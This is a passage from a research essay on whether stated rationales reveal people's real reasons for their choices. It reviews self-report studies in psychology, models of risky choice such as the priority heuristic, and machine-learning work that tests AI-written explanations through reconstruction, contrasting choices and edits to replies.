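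This is a good argument if the errors are random, but some may not be. For example, a person might reject every home on a very busy road and otherwise ignore traffic. The model has no such rule, so it might give traffic a moderate weight. If the person has forgotten the rule and reports that traffic mattered moderately, their report will match the model but be wrong about how they chose.

A person can also report their reasons correctly when a model gets them wrong. *Unconscious influences on decision making* (Newell and Shanks, 2014) describes a study in which researchers interviewed 19 flight instructors about how they made their judgments. For 12 of the instructors, the policy they described predicted their judgments better than weights fitted to those judgments did.

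The weights also describe general priorities, not the reason for any one choice. Someone who weighed five attributes but sometimes overlooked one could report the weights accurately and still be wrong about why they chose one particular home over another.

The researchers needed about 100 choices to estimate one person's weights accurately. The median Chatbot Arena user in the SynthesizeMe benchmark supplied seven pairs. With so few choices, a user's own account may be better evidence of what they care about than the choices are.

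### Weaker self-knowledge about schools

Results were less encouraging when a similar method was applied to school choice. Cash and Oppenheimer (2024), in *Parental rights or parental wrongs*, had people make 14 choices, each among three hypothetical high schools that differed in features such as graduation rate and test scores. People then stated what percentage of their decisions had depended on each feature. Across four studies, the average correlation between these stated weights and the weights fitted to their choices ranged from 0.34 to 0.54. In the first study, the stated weights would have led to a different school in 18% of the choices. Parents of high-school-aged children did about as well as a general sample.

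These correlations aren't directly comparable with those for homes. Morris and colleagues measured whether a person who cared more about size than about the kitchen said so. Cash and Oppenheimer measured whether people who cared more about graduation rates than other people did also gave graduation rates a higher percentage. If everyone put graduation rates first and said so, people could do well on the first measure and badly on the second. The second is arguably more relevant to a personalised system, which has to account for how each user differs from the rest.

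Estimates from 14 choices are also noisy. To allow for this, Cash and Oppenheimer simulated people who always picked the school that scored highest on their stated weights, and got average correlations of 0.77 to 0.79 in the first three studies. Real people are less consistent, so even someone who knew their own priorities perfectly would probably get a lower correlation. The gap between the real and simulated correlations therefore reflects both inconsistency and poor self-knowledge, and the study can't show how much each contributes.

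### Replies to Nisbett and Wilson

Smith and Miller (1978), in *Limits on Perception of Cognitive Processes*, objected that nothing could refute Nisbett and Wilson's claim that people have no direct access to the causes of their choices, because Nisbett and Wilson took wrong reasons as evidence that people lacked access and could attribute right ones to a theory that happened to be correct. Smith and Miller also argued that several of the experiments used the wrong statistical tests. When they reanalysed the study in which women judged a job applicant, they found clear evidence that the women had some access to what had influenced them.

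Adair and Spinner (1981), in *Subjects' access to cognitive processes*, criticised the comparison with observers. If a person and an observer give the same reason, the person may be guessing too, or they may know their reason and it may be ordinary enough for anyone to guess. A thirsty runner who says they drank because they were thirsty isn't guessing, even though a passer-by would have said the same. Agreement with observers is therefore weak evidence against self-knowledge. The result is easier to interpret when people do better than observers, as they did with homes and films. Newell and Shanks cite several studies from the 1980s in which people also did better.

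In *Verbal Reports as Data*, Ericsson and Simon (1980) argued that many of the experiments had asked for things people could not remember. Readers of the *Rabbit, Run* scene had to say how the story would have affected them without the description of the crib. They had never read that version, so they had no memory of it and had to guess. In other experiments, the effect existed only as a difference between two groups, and nobody in one group could have noticed how the other behaved.

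The two sides disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Nisbett and Wilson thought people do know some things, such as what they are paying attention to and the intermediate results of their thinking. Ericsson and Simon point out that their own theory predicts people can report these same things. The dispute is mostly about influences that people never attended to, where the critics' case is weaker. Smith and Miller suggested that the shoppers in the stockings experiment compared each pair with the one before and kept the later one if it was no worse. Quality would then have been their real reason, and position would only have set the order in which they looked. This could well be true, but as Newell and Shanks acknowledge, nobody asked the shoppers whether they had done this.

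Researchers still disagree about unconscious influences on decisions. Newell and Shanks reviewed research on several kinds of decision and found little convincing evidence of such influences. Their reply to commentators, *The Primacy of Conscious Decision Making*, reports that some agreed with them and others disputed their assumptions and their criteria for a fair test. According to Dewey's *Balancing the evidential scales for the mental unconscious*, their 2023 book argues that much of the evidence for unconscious influence fails to replicate.

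### Conditions that favour accurate reports

Smith and Miller recommended that researchers stop asking whether people have access to their reasons and ask when they do. Ericsson and Simon answered that people can report what passed through short-term memory if someone asks before they lose it. Short-term memory holds only the few things a person has just attended to. Someone who multiplies 17 by 45 in their head can report reaching 315 along the way, but they can't report how they knew that 3 plus 4 is 7, because the answer just came to them. When people are asked about something that never entered short-term memory or that they have since lost, they have to infer the answer, and they may not realise they are inferring.

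This is why Ericsson and Simon favour thinking aloud, in which people say whatever they are thinking while they do a task. In one card-sorting experiment they discuss, people said where they would put each card and then did so on all but 11 of 34,408 trials. Sorting cards by a rule is much simpler than choosing between two replies, though. *A comparison of concurrent and retrospective verbal protocol analysis* (2000) studied decision making, which is closer to preferences. It found that people said more, and revealed more about the steps they took, when they spoke while deciding than when they reported afterwards. The extra detail isn't necessarily accurate, but a person who is still deciding has no finished choice to justify.

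People thinking aloud also leave things out. They tend to fall silent when a task gets hard, and they can't mention what they never noticed. If a user says "good, there's a link" while reading reply A, that is decent evidence that the source caught their attention. But the reply's length may also have mattered, even if they never mention it.

People report their reasons more accurately when they are asked soon after choosing and when the question is specific. "What were you thinking when you picked this one?" prompts them to recall a particular choice, while "How do you usually choose?" prompts them to theorize about their choices. Newell and Shanks describe an experiment by Lagnado and colleagues in which people made a series of predictions from several clues and, after each prediction, rated how much they had relied on each clue. Their ratings closely tracked the weights fitted to their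 predictions. By contrast, when 13 stockbrokers stated their weights after judging many stocks, the correlation with the fitted weights was only 0.34. This may be partly because the brokers reported what matters in the stock market instead of what had mattered to them.

People can sometimes recognise a policy that they would struggle to describe. Harries and colleagues (also cited by Newell and Shanks) had doctors decide on prescriptions for 130 hypothetical patients. Ten months later, each doctor looked at charts of 12 sets of fitted weights and picked the three that seemed most like their own. Their own set was among the three 48% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. Skilled questioning may also help. *A gap in Nisbett and Wilson's findings* (Petitmengin, Remillieux and colleagues, 2013) reports a version of the choice-blindness experiment in which an expert guided people through a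 description of their choice. These people detected 80% of the swaps. This shows that they remembered what they had chosen, but not necessarily that they knew why.

People probably report their reasons much more accurately when the attributes are explicit. Morris and colleagues labeled every attribute in a table, so people knew which attributes they could consider and what to call them. They acknowledge that few real choices are presented this way and that people may be less aware of attributes that nobody has spelled out.

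Repetition can make reasons easier or harder to report. People who make a hundred similar choices may settle on a simple rule that is easy to report. But with practice, people stop attending to the steps they take. In an experiment that Ericsson and Simon cite, people who practised a list of word pairs for ten extra rounds were less likely to report the associations that had helped them learn it. Similarly, a user who has clicked on thousands of replies may choose quickly and consistently but struggle to explain why.

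### Asking the user about the short, sourced reply

The user who preferred reply A could well have noticed and remembered its length and its source, since both are easy to see and name. The tone of B is harder to put into words, and the user may not have noticed the order of the replies at all. The user's stated reason is therefore better evidence about length and source than about tone and order.

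Even an imperfect answer can do something that a correct prediction can't. In the earlier example, the outcome filter left the ratio of brevity to source at 5 to 2. The user's answer can change it. Imagine that one of these was the real reason and that the user names one of them. If we ask straight after the click, suppose that users give their real reason 80% of the time. If we ask a week later, suppose that users who wanted a source still say so 80% of the time, but that 60% of those who wanted a short reply also say it was the source, because that sounds more sensible. With these invented figures, the chance that the stated reason is the real one is:

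| What the user says | Asked at once | Asked a week later |
|---|---|---|
| "It had a source" | 62% | 35% |
| "It was short" | 91% | 83% |

When a user says "it had a source" a week later, the chance that the source was the real reason barely changes from 29%. "It was short" is still good evidence that brevity was the real reason, partly because brevity was more likely to begin with and partly because few users would say it if it weren't true. How strongly a stated reason counts as evidence therefore depends on what people with other reasons would have said.

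Telling users in advance that they must explain their choices may make the explanations more accurate but the choices less typical. Ericsson and Simon expect thinking aloud to leave a person's thinking mostly unchanged, but a request for explanations makes people consider things they would otherwise have ignored. An annotator who has to justify a preference might look for a source, find one in response A, and choose A because of it. The source would then be the annotator's real reason, even if the same person at home would have chosen A for being short. This makes the written reasons in HelpSteer3 more believable as accounts of the annotators' judgments, but a weaker guide to why ordinary users choose one response over another.

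Errors in stated reasons also limit how well any model can score against them. If one stated reason in five were wrong, a model that always gave the real reason would disagree with the annotators 20% of the time. Some of the mismatches that Wang and colleagues counted against models could therefore be the annotators' mistakes. Identifying those would require evidence other than what the annotators wrote.

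## Different thinking that leads to the same choices

A person's choices are evidence about their reasons that doesn't depend on what the person says. But very different ways of thinking can lead to the same choices, which is why psychologists still disagree about how people choose between gambles, even after recording many thousands of these choices.

Some theories of choice are "as-if" models, which hold that people choose as if they were doing a certain calculation, whether or not they actually do it. Schulte-Mecklenbeck, Kühberger and Ranyard (2011), in *The role of process data in the development and testing*, contrast these with process models, which also try to describe the mental steps that lead to the choice. They imagine an experiment in which people's choices fit prospect theory, a leading theory in which people judge outcomes as gains or losses and give small probabilities too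 much weight. The same people think aloud as they choose and rarely mention anything the theory describes. Schulte-Mecklenbeck and colleagues expect that most researchers would keep the theory and disregard what people said, and think that doing so is reasonable for an as-if model but not for a process model.

A rationale such as "The user chose A because it was short" is a small process model, because it describes something that happened in the user's mind. But the outcome filter tests it only as an as-if model, by checking whether it predicts the choice.

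### Two rules for one gamble

The oldest theory of gambling says that people choose the option with the highest expected value, which is the average amount it would pay if they could take it many times. If a gamble pays amount $x_i$ with probability $p_i$, then

$$EV = p_1x_1 + p_2x_2 + \dots + p_nx_n$$

Later theories, including prospect theory, adjust the amounts and probabilities but keep the multiplying and adding. Brandstätter, Gigerenzer and Hertwig (2006), in *The Priority Heuristic*, proposed a rule that does neither. For gambles with two possible gains, it works as follows:

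1. Compare the worst outcomes. If they differ by at least a tenth of the largest gain on offer (rounded to a convenient number such as 5, 10 or 20), take the gamble with the better worst outcome.
2. Otherwise, compare the chances of getting the worst outcome. If they differ by at least 10 percentage points, take the gamble with the lower chance.
3. Otherwise, take the gamble with the better best outcome.

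Suppose someone can have $27 for sure (option A) or a gamble that pays $25 with a probability of 90% and $92 with a probability of 10% (option B). The expected value of B is $0.9 \times 25 + 0.1 \times 92 = 31.70$ dollars, so a person who maximises expected value takes B. A person who uses the priority heuristic first compares the worst outcomes, $27 and $25. These differ by $2, which is below the $10 threshold, so they next compare the chances of the worst outcome, 100% for A and 90% for B. That difference is just enough to decide the choice, so this person also takes B, without multiplying anything. Someone who looks only at the largest prize takes B as well.

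Choosing B rules out some explanations. A person who cared only about the worst outcome would have taken A. But "it pays more on average", "I was less likely to end up with the worst outcome" and "I wanted a shot at $92" all predict B, and the filter would keep all three.

The rules lead to different choices in other gambles. In one that Brandstätter and colleagues discuss, a person chooses between a 74% chance of 88 points and an 86% chance of 19 points, with nothing otherwise.

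| Rule | $27 for sure (A) or 90% $25, 10% $92 (B) | 74% chance of 88 (A) or 86% chance of 19 (B) |
|---|---|---|
| Highest expected value | B (31.70 against 27) | A (65.1 against 16.3) |
| Priority heuristic | B | B |
| Best largest prize | B | A |
| Best worst outcome | A | No preference |

Most people chose A in the second gamble, so the heuristic's prediction was wrong. Brandstätter and colleagues say the heuristic is meant for difficult choices and works best when the larger expected value is no more than about twice the smaller.

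Across four sets of gambles with 260 problems in total, the heuristic predicted 87% of the majority choices. Cumulative prospect theory, a later version of prospect theory, predicted 77% on average. Yet when Brandstätter and colleagues compared the predictions of many rules, a version of cumulative prospect theory agreed with the heuristic most often, 89% of the time. Cumulative prospect theory describes a person who weighs and adds everything, while the heuristic describes a person who may stop after comparing two numbers. Only the 11% of problems on which they disagree can help to decide between them.

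How closely two theories' predictions agreed depended more on the data used to set their adjustable numbers than on the thinking the theories described. Cumulative prospect theory and a different theory made the same predictions 96% of the time when researchers fitted both to the same gambles. Two versions of cumulative prospect theory fitted to different sets of gambles agreed as little as 60% of the time. A good fit is therefore much weaker evidence about how people think than about what they choose. *Utility-free heuristic models of two-option choice can mimic predictions of utility-stage models* makes a similar point about a rule that compares options only on the feature where they vary most. The rule never calculates either option's overall value, but it can mimic the predictions of theories in which people do.

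### What people looked at

Unlike an as-if model, the priority heuristic makes predictions about the steps people take. Brandstätter and colleagues tested one of these predictions themselves. If people stop as soon as one comparison is decisive, they should choose faster when the first comparison is enough than when they need all three. For gambles with two outcomes, the median time of 121 students was 9.3 seconds when one comparison was enough and 10.1 seconds when they needed three. For gambles with five outcomes, the medians were 10.3 and 11.8 seconds. This fits the heuristic, but people might be slower for other reasons when two gambles have similar worst outcomes.

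In *Process Models Deserve Process Data*, Johnson, Schulte-Mecklenbeck and Willemsen (2008) looked at the steps more directly using Mouselab, a program that hides each amount and each probability behind an on-screen box and records which boxes people open and in what order. People who calculate an expected value have to combine each amount with its probability, so they should move back and forth between the two. People who use the heuristic should compare the same feature across gambles, such as the two worst outcomes, and look at the worst outcomes more than the best ones.

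Johnson and colleagues found that the heuristic explained some of the attention people paid to the amounts, but not their frequent moves between amounts and probabilities. Of the 28 tests they reported, 11 matched the heuristic's predictions, three showed the opposite and 14 were not significant. They concluded that the heuristic does not explain major features of how people gather information.

Brandstätter, Gigerenzer and Hertwig agreed in *Postscript* (2008) that the moves between amounts and probabilities were the most important of the failed tests, but disputed what the moves showed. People have to read a gamble before they can apply any rule, and reading each amount followed by its probability produces four such moves in a problem with eight boxes. With this first reading included, the heuristic predicts that 42–50% of all moves will be between an amount and its probability, while weighing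 and adding predicts 57%. This is a fair point, but including the first reading makes the heuristic harder to test. Brandstätter and colleagues acknowledged that the recordings don't clearly show where reading ends and choosing begins.

They also note that the answer depends on how people's thinking is measured. In an older study by Russo and Dosher, roughly half of people's eye-movement patterns showed feature-by-feature comparisons of the options, but more than two-thirds of what they said about their choices described such comparisons. So their descriptions made their thinking seem more like the heuristic than their eye movements did.

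Five years later, Pachur, Hertwig and colleagues (2013), a team that included the researchers who proposed the heuristic, tested both accounts against new recordings. For *Testing process predictions of models of risky choice*, they had 40 students in Berlin choose between 24 pairs of gambles with similar expected values.

| Moves from one box to the next | Priority heuristic | Weighing and adding | Students |
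|---|---|---|---|
| Between an amount and its probability | 42–50% | 57% | 35–38% |
| Other moves within one gamble | 20–25% | 29% | 17–19% |
| Between gambles, on the same feature | 25–33% | 14% | 23–26% |

The students' moves were closer to the heuristic's predictions in every row. But about a fifth of the moves were of kinds neither account predicted, and other results went against the heuristic. Students looked at the best outcomes slightly more often than the worst, and they opened slightly fewer boxes in problems where the heuristic requires more comparisons. For ten predictions about which boxes people would open most, the results favoured the heuristic on three, weighing and adding on two, and neither on five.

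Pachur and colleagues concluded that how often people look at a feature has little to do with how much weight they give it. How often they looked depended mainly on how similar the gambles were, so attention is also an uncertain guide to reasons. In a second experiment, people seemed to rely more on the heuristic for difficult choices and to make more trade-offs in easy ones, which suggests that no single account describes all their choices.

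Prospect theory is no better as a description of thought. Glöckner and Herbold, cited by Schulte-Mecklenbeck and colleagues, found that it predicts choices well but that its assumptions about the process have to be rejected. So both theories predict choices much better than chance, but neither matches how people were observed to make them.

### A model rewarded for predicting gamblers

In *Using Reinforcement Learning to Train Large Language Models to Explain Human Decisions*, Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2025) later tried to get explanations of such choices from a language model. They trained Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, on 13,102 problems from choices13k, the largest dataset of human choices between gambles, and kept another 1,462 for testing. They prompted the model to act as a psychological theorist, reason step by step, and then estimate what percentage of people chose each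 option.

The model wrote 12 answers to each problem, and reinforcement learning favoured those with above-average rewards. If $p_B$ is the share of people who chose option B and $o_B$ is the model's estimate, the reward for an answer $o$ to problem $q$ was

$$R(q,o) = \begin{cases} 1 - |o_B - p_B| & \text{if the two estimates are valid and sum to 1} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The reward was a graded version of the outcome filter. If 71% of people chose B and the model estimated 60%, the reward was 0.89. Answers in the right format, with the reasoning before the estimate, received a bonus of up to 0.5.

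Zhu, Xie and colleagues also trained the same model in two ways to give the percentages without reasoning. One was ordinary training on the correct answers. The other copied the method behind Centaur, a model built to predict human behaviour, and trained the model only on the figures for people's choices. The mean squared error on the test problems was 0.0148 for the model that reasoned and 0.0144 and 0.0155 for the two that didn't. None of the differences was significant, and all three correspond to a typical error of about 12 percentage points. The explanations brought no measurable gain in prediction, though a small benefit from reasoning could have been missed. An earlier neural network that used only the numbers and wrote no explanations had done better than all three, with an error of 0.0113.

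To find out what the explanations contained, Zhu, Xie and colleagues split them into separate thoughts and had GPT-4.1 label each one with psychological terms. The most common labels were:

| Reason | Times mentioned |
|---|---|
| Expected value | 6,495 |
| Risk aversion (a dislike of uncertain outcomes) | 5,210 |
| Loss aversion (minding a loss more than an equal gain pleases) | 1,676 |
| Certainty effect (an extra liking for sure things) | 1,453 |
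| Risk seeking | 710 |
| Probability weighting (treating chances as larger or smaller than they are) | 470 |

Zhu, Xie and colleagues take this as a sign that researchers should pay more attention to rational accounts of human choice. The counts are weak evidence for that. The model already calculated expected values and discussed attitudes to risk before the training, which may have left this reasoning in place because it did no harm. The prompt for GPT-4.1 also gave expected value, loss aversion and risk aversion as examples of suitable labels, and these turned out to be the three most common. The priority heuristic predicts many of the same choices as theories that weigh and add, but the paper's long list of reasons doesn't name it.

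### Choices that came from a known rule

The best part of the study is a set of control experiments in which Zhu, Xie and colleagues replaced the human choices with artificial ones, so they knew exactly what had produced each choice.

In the first control, a rule assigned everyone the option with the higher expected value and split the choices evenly if there was a tie. The model's reasons shifted strongly toward calculating and comparing expected values, even though nobody had given it the rule. But risk aversion was still the second most common reason, although it had played no part in any choice. Loss aversion and the certainty effect also appeared. Zhu, Xie and colleagues suggest that these reasons appeared because the model was still prompted to explain human behaviour.

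The reward did little to remove these false reasons. A model could write that people dislike risk, add that B pays more on average, predict that 100% would choose B, and still get the full reward.

The second control used a rule that the model was less likely to propose on its own. The artificial choosers ignored the amounts and probabilities and tended to prefer the option with fewer possible outcomes. If A had one outcome and B had two, two-thirds of them chose A. The model learned to predict these choices with an average reward approaching 0.97, so its estimates were off by about 3 percentage points. References to complexity became more common during training, but they rose only from about 16th to about 6th place among the reasons the model gave.

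Zhu, Xie and colleagues rightly present this as evidence that the explanations adapt to the data. But for someone who wants to know the real reason, it is the most worrying result in the paper. Complexity was the only thing that mattered and the predictions were nearly perfect, yet about five other reasons came up more often than complexity. Some of those may have been other names for a liking for simplicity. But a false reason could also survive if it predicted the same choices. A sure gain has only one outcome, so "people like certainty" and "people dislike complexity" both predict that most people will prefer it to a gamble. A reader who didn't know the rule would probably have found the certainty explanation more convincing.

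In the third control, the shares were random numbers. The model ended up predicting 50% for every problem, and its reasoning often turned into gibberish in several languages. This is partly reassuring, because the model didn't keep producing sensible explanations for choices that had none. It also shows that a response can earn a high reward even when its reasoning is meaningless. If the shares are spread evenly between 0% and 100%, an estimate of 50% is off by 25 points on average, so the average reward was about 0.75 out of 1.

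### Giving one model another's reasoning

The explanations may still have influenced the model's own predictions. Zhu, Xie and colleagues checked this by removing the final estimate from each answer and having a different version of the model complete the answer. The table gives the mean squared error for each combination.

| Model that made the estimate | Model that wrote the reasoning | Error |
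|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | 0.0694 |
| Original | Trained with the reward | 0.0212 |
| Trained with the reward | Trained with the reward | 0.0148 |
| Trained with the reward | Original | 0.0695 |
| Original | Trained on the answers | 0.0785 |
| Original | Trained by the Centaur method | 0.0728 |

The original model closed nearly 90% of the gap in error between the two models when it was given the rewarded model's reasoning, and the rewarded model lost all of its improvement when it was given the original model's. Compared with the personas in SynthesizeMe, which didn't help the larger model at all, this is strong evidence that the text produced the prediction (premise 2).

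However, the text may have worked only because it still contained a prediction. Zhu, Xie and colleagues say they removed the computer-readable final estimate, but they also report that the reasoning often included a concluding prediction. If a sentence such as "most people, perhaps 70%, will choose B" remained, the other model only had to copy the number, even if the reasons before it were wrong or irrelevant.

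The last two rows concern the models trained to predict without reasoning. When Zhu, Xie and colleagues asked these models to reason anyway, the explanations didn't help the original model at all, although the models could predict people's choices as well as the rewarded model. Ordinary training on the answers made the explanations mention expected value more often, while the Centaur method made them mention it less often. The two models predicted human choices about equally well, but their explanations would have given readers different impressions of how people choose.

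Zhu, Xie and colleagues got a similar result when they repeated the experiment with a smaller model, Gemma-2-2B. The two versions without reasoning had errors of 0.0162 and 0.0163, only slightly worse than the larger model. The version that had to reason first had an error of 0.0526, and it failed to calculate and compare expected values. The small model could learn to predict people's choices without being able to write a useful explanation of them.

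### What experts and the model already believed

Zhu, Xie and colleagues also asked 20 volunteers to judge the explanations. The volunteers were mostly graduate students and researchers, and half were from psychology or cognitive science. In each of ten trials, they saw one explanation from the original model and one from the rewarded model, with the predictions removed, and picked the more reasonable one. They preferred the rewarded model's explanation 61.5% of the time, which is significantly but not far above chance. GPT-4.1 rated the explanations too. Its scores rose modestly at first, levelled off after about a third of the training and fell slightly near the end, while the rewarded model's prediction error was lowest late in the training.

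These ratings measure plausibility. The volunteers knew the gamble and rated their knowledge of the research at 3.5 out of 5 on average, but they knew no more than the model about what people were thinking. An expert who believes that people are averse to risk will find an explanation based on risk aversion reasonable, even in the control where it was false.

The volunteers and the model had probably also learned from much of the same research. Zhu, Xie and colleagues acknowledge that their training may only bring out theories that a model has already learned. For example, they say that a model built before prospect theory was invented would probably not have discovered it, however many choices it had to predict. If people used a rule that nobody had written about, the model would most likely explain their choices with the nearest familiar theory, and the reward would favour whichever of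 these theories predicted best.

### Shares of people and single people

Even a perfect explanation of these data would be about groups, because the model was given only the percentage of people who chose each option, not any one person's choice. If 71% chose B, some may have compared the averages, others may have wanted the large prize, and a few may have clicked at random. "Most people prefer the higher average, but some avoid risk" could describe the whole group well, but we couldn't learn from it which of these reasons any one person had.

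Rules that predict majority choices well can be much less accurate about individuals. The priority heuristic predicted 87% of majority choices in the 260 problems but 62.6% of the individual choices that Pachur and colleagues recorded, though the gambles were different. Cumulative prospect theory predicted 58.9% of those individual choices, as did a rule that adds up the possible amounts in each gamble and ignores their probabilities.

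A theory can even predict what most people choose in every case without describing how any of them decides. For example, a third of people might always choose by the worst outcome, a third by its probability, and a third by the best outcome. Whenever gamble B is better on two of these features and gamble A on the other, two-thirds of people would choose B. A psychologist could predict every majority choice by assuming that people count the advantages of each gamble. A model that gave the same explanation and estimated 67% would earn nearly the full reward, even though its explanation would be wrong about every person in the data.

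## Tests that can tell real reasons from lucky ones

To show that a rationale states a person's real reason, researchers need evidence that would have been different if the person had chosen for another reason. A single correct prediction rarely provides such evidence. Several tests provide stronger evidence, but researchers have so far tried most of them on models rather than people.

### Reconstructing the action from the explanation

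Zhu and colleagues built Recon for actions that are much harder to guess than a choice between two replies. They tried to predict what eight people would say or write next in a conversation. The eight were two US Supreme Court justices, two British prime ministers, two podcast hosts and two Reddit users. The method has three steps:

1. A model reads the conversation and the person's actual reply, then writes four backward rationales. The prompt forbids it to quote the reply or allude to it.
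2. A second model, which doesn't see the actual reply, reads the conversation and one of the rationales, then writes the reply it would expect. (In most of the experiments, this is the same model in a fresh call.)
3. A judge model scores how closely each reconstructed reply matches the real one in style, intent and values. Recon keeps the rationale that led to the closest match.

This test catches rationales that fit an action but are not enough to predict it. For example, a model told only that a café customer was thirsty would probably not predict that the customer ordered orange juice.

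In the example of the two replies, Recon does little to show whether the user chose A for its brevity or its source. A second model will pick A whether it is given "the user wanted something short" or "the user wanted a source". With only two options, the test is almost the same as the outcome filter. It is stronger for open-ended actions, because a wrong rationale is much less likely to lead to the right reply by luck.

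That advantage shrinks if the rationale reveals the reply. The prompt calls for thoughts that arrive at what to say, why and how, so a rationale can pass by paraphrasing the reply. One rationale correctly stated that the prime minister meant to attack the opposition rather than defend himself. This helps a model reconstruct his answer, but it describes what he did more than why he did it.

Zhu and colleagues tested whether the selected rationales were useful by attaching them to eight past examples of a person's replies. A model then used these examples to write the person's reply in a new conversation. It also wrote a reply using ordinary backward rationales, with no selection, and the judge decided which reply was closer to the real one. Excluding ties, the judge chose the Recon reply 54.7% of the time with Qwen3-8B and 53.5% of the time with GPT-5-mini.

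The judge was the same model that had scored the reconstructions, so its biases may have favoured Recon. With a separate judge, GPT-5.6 Terra, the win rate for Qwen3-8B fell to 52.1% (95% confidence interval 50.4% to 53.9%), and only the Supreme Court conversations showed a clear advantage. Two human raters compared 100 pairs of replies by GPT-5-mini and preferred Recon's version 60.7% of the time on average, excluding ties. Recon's advantage is probably real but small.

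Zhu and colleagues also trained a model in a way that resembles applying the outcome filter repeatedly. The model wrote reasoning and then a reply, and its reward depended only on how well the reply matched the real one. When they attached this model's reasoning to the examples, it won only 38.4% of comparisons against ordinary backward rationales. Rewarding a model for accurate actions can therefore produce worse reasoning than no selection at all. The comparison is somewhat unfair, though, because this model wrote its reasoning without seeing the real reply, so some of that reasoning probably led to a different one.

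A control experiment tested whether the rationales contained anything specific to the person. On the Supreme Court conversations, Recon won 61.3% of comparisons when the examples and rationales came from the justice whose remarks the model had to predict. When they came from someone else, it won 49.0%, so the advantage disappeared. This shows that the rationales contained information about the right person, but that information could be a lasting habit, such as a justice's usual way of questioning lawyers, rather than the reason for any one remark. The same kind of check would help with SynthesizeMe's personas.

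Nobody knows what the eight people were really thinking, so Zhu and colleagues ran another test in which GPT-5-mini replaced the podcast hosts and wrote its reasoning before its replies. Qwen3-8B had to predict those replies using examples that contained either GPT-5-mini's reasoning or backward rationales that Qwen3-8B had written itself. The version with GPT-5-mini's reasoning won 56.4% of 307 comparisons.

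This gives some support to the idea that true reasons predict better than invented ones, but the invented ones still won 43.6% of the time. GPT-5-mini is also the stronger model, so its reasoning may have helped because it was better written. It also isn't certain that this reasoning produced its replies. Zhu and colleagues state that neither successful reconstruction nor this probe establishes that Recon recovers a person's true reasoning.

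### Choices on which rival reasons disagree

We can't tell from the user's choice of A whether brevity or the source mattered, because A has both. We can find out by using new pairs that separate the two. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) shows how much difference this makes, using simulated robots and preferences. Each scene contained a large cube and a small one, and the simulated user always preferred the robot to handle the large one. In the training data for one task, the large cube was always red.

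A reward model trained on these preferences predicted 98% of further choices of the same kind. When Hwang and colleagues swapped the colours, its accuracy fell to 54%. A version that used camera images fell from 83% to 17%, so its predictions depended mostly on colour. Before the swap, the explanations "because it is larger" and "because it is red" would have passed the outcome filter equally often.

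When the model learned two tasks together, its accuracy after the colour swap rose from 60% without reasons to 82% with a method that ties each preference to its stated reason. Accuracy was still 78% when only a quarter of the preferences came with a reason. The experiment was set up so that the stated reasons were true, so these results show how useful a true reason can be but don't measure how often people or models would give one.

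Researchers could do the same with the user who preferred the short, sourced reply. Suppose they show the user three new pairs in which the replies are equally friendly and accurate:

| New pair | Cares only about brevity | Cares only about sources | Cares about both, brevity more | Cares about both, sources more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short without a source, or long with one | Short | Long | Short | Long |
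| Both short, only one with a source | No preference | Sourced | Sourced | Sourced |
| Both with a source, only one short | Short | No preference | Short | Short |

Each of the four users responds differently to these pairs, so their choices would tell them apart if they chose consistently. Real users don't, but a few choices can still be strong evidence. In the earlier example, the model was two and a half times as likely to give brevity as its explanation as to give the source. If those are the starting odds for what the user cares about, the probability that they care about sources is 29%. If a user who cares about sources picks the long, sourced reply 90% of the time, and one who cares about brevity picks it 10% of the time, then picking it once raises that probability to 78%, and picking it again in a second pair raises it to 97%.

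Testing a rationale on new choices will show if it names the wrong lasting taste, but can miss that it names the wrong reason for the original choice. The hurried user who values sources, but never noticed that A had one, would pick the sourced reply in every new pair. The results would then seem to support the false rationale that they chose A for its source.

The test also depends on someone having thought of the right rivals, and "sources" may be too broad a description of what people want. In *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026) analysed 12,249 comparisons in which researchers had chosen between answers to scientific questions. In a regression that held other features fixed, answers that drew on a wider variety of sources won slightly more often, by 1.8 percentage points for each standard deviation of difference, but answers with more citations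 in total won less often, by 3.5 points. Length made no significant difference. A rationale would therefore tend to get the direction of the effect right if it credited the variety of an answer's sources, but not if it credited the number of citations.

Four language models that judged the same pairs gave more weight to variety than people did, with effects of 5.2 to 7.5 points. A model that explains people's choices might overrate variety in the same way. However, Hou and colleagues analysed existing answers instead of building pairs, so features they didn't measure could account for part of these effects. Their estimates are also averages across researchers and could be wrong about any one of them.

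### Editing the replies and asking again

An edit tests the original choice more directly, because it changes the supposed reason and leaves the rest of the pair alone. Suppose B's friendly tone would win the user over whenever nothing else separated the replies. Three users who all chose A at first, each for a single reason or cause, would then respond to edits as follows:

| Change to the original pair | Chose A because it was short | Chose A for its source | Chose A because it came first |
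|---|---|---|---|
| Remove A's source | A | B | A |
| Give B an equally good source | A | B | A |
| Make A as long as B | B | A | A |
| Make B as short as A | B | A | A |
| Swap the order | A | A | B |

Removing the source and swapping the order are enough to tell these three users apart. The other edits serve as checks. For example, a user who switches to B when A loses its source may be switching only because the edit made A read badly. This is much less likely if the user also switches when B gains a source.

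Removing the source from A can expose the lucky rationale about the hurried user, because that user would still choose A. But such edits can't distinguish a user for whom either brevity or a source was enough from one who chose A for its brevity and would have looked for a source only if the replies had been equally long. Researchers might tell these two users apart by hiding the sources until the user clicks to see them, much as Mouselab hides the amounts in a gamble. A user who chose A without clicking can't have chosen it for its source.

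He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *RewardExplainer*, used edits to test explanations of reward models' preferences. Each explanation names a concrete feature that is more evident in the reply with the higher score. A language model adds this feature to the lower-scoring reply and removes it from the higher-scoring one, changing as little else as it can. Write $r$ for the reward model's score, $y^H$ and $y^L$ for the higher- and lower-scoring replies, and $m$ for the feature. The explanation passes both edits when

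$$r(y^L_{+m}) > r(y^L) \quad \text{and} \quad r(y^H_{-m}) < r(y^H)$$

For example, one prompt asked why cattle can fly, and the explanation was that the preferred reply answered the question before giving background. When the language model added "No—cattle cannot fly" to the start of the other reply, that reply's score rose from 0.30 to 3.03. When the model moved the preferred reply's answer below the background, that reply's score fell from 7.06 to 5.75.

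He and colleagues tested three explanations for each of 300 pairs. They also had a model read each explanation and pick the reply that fitted it better, which is close to what the outcome filter checks. For one of their trained explainers, 91.6% of the explanations pointed to the reply that the reward model preferred, but only 48.4% passed both edits. So at least 47% of the explanations that predicted correctly failed at least one edit. The figures for GPT-4o, which had no special training for this task, were 74.6% and 35.6%. An outcome filter would therefore have kept many explanations that the edits did not support.

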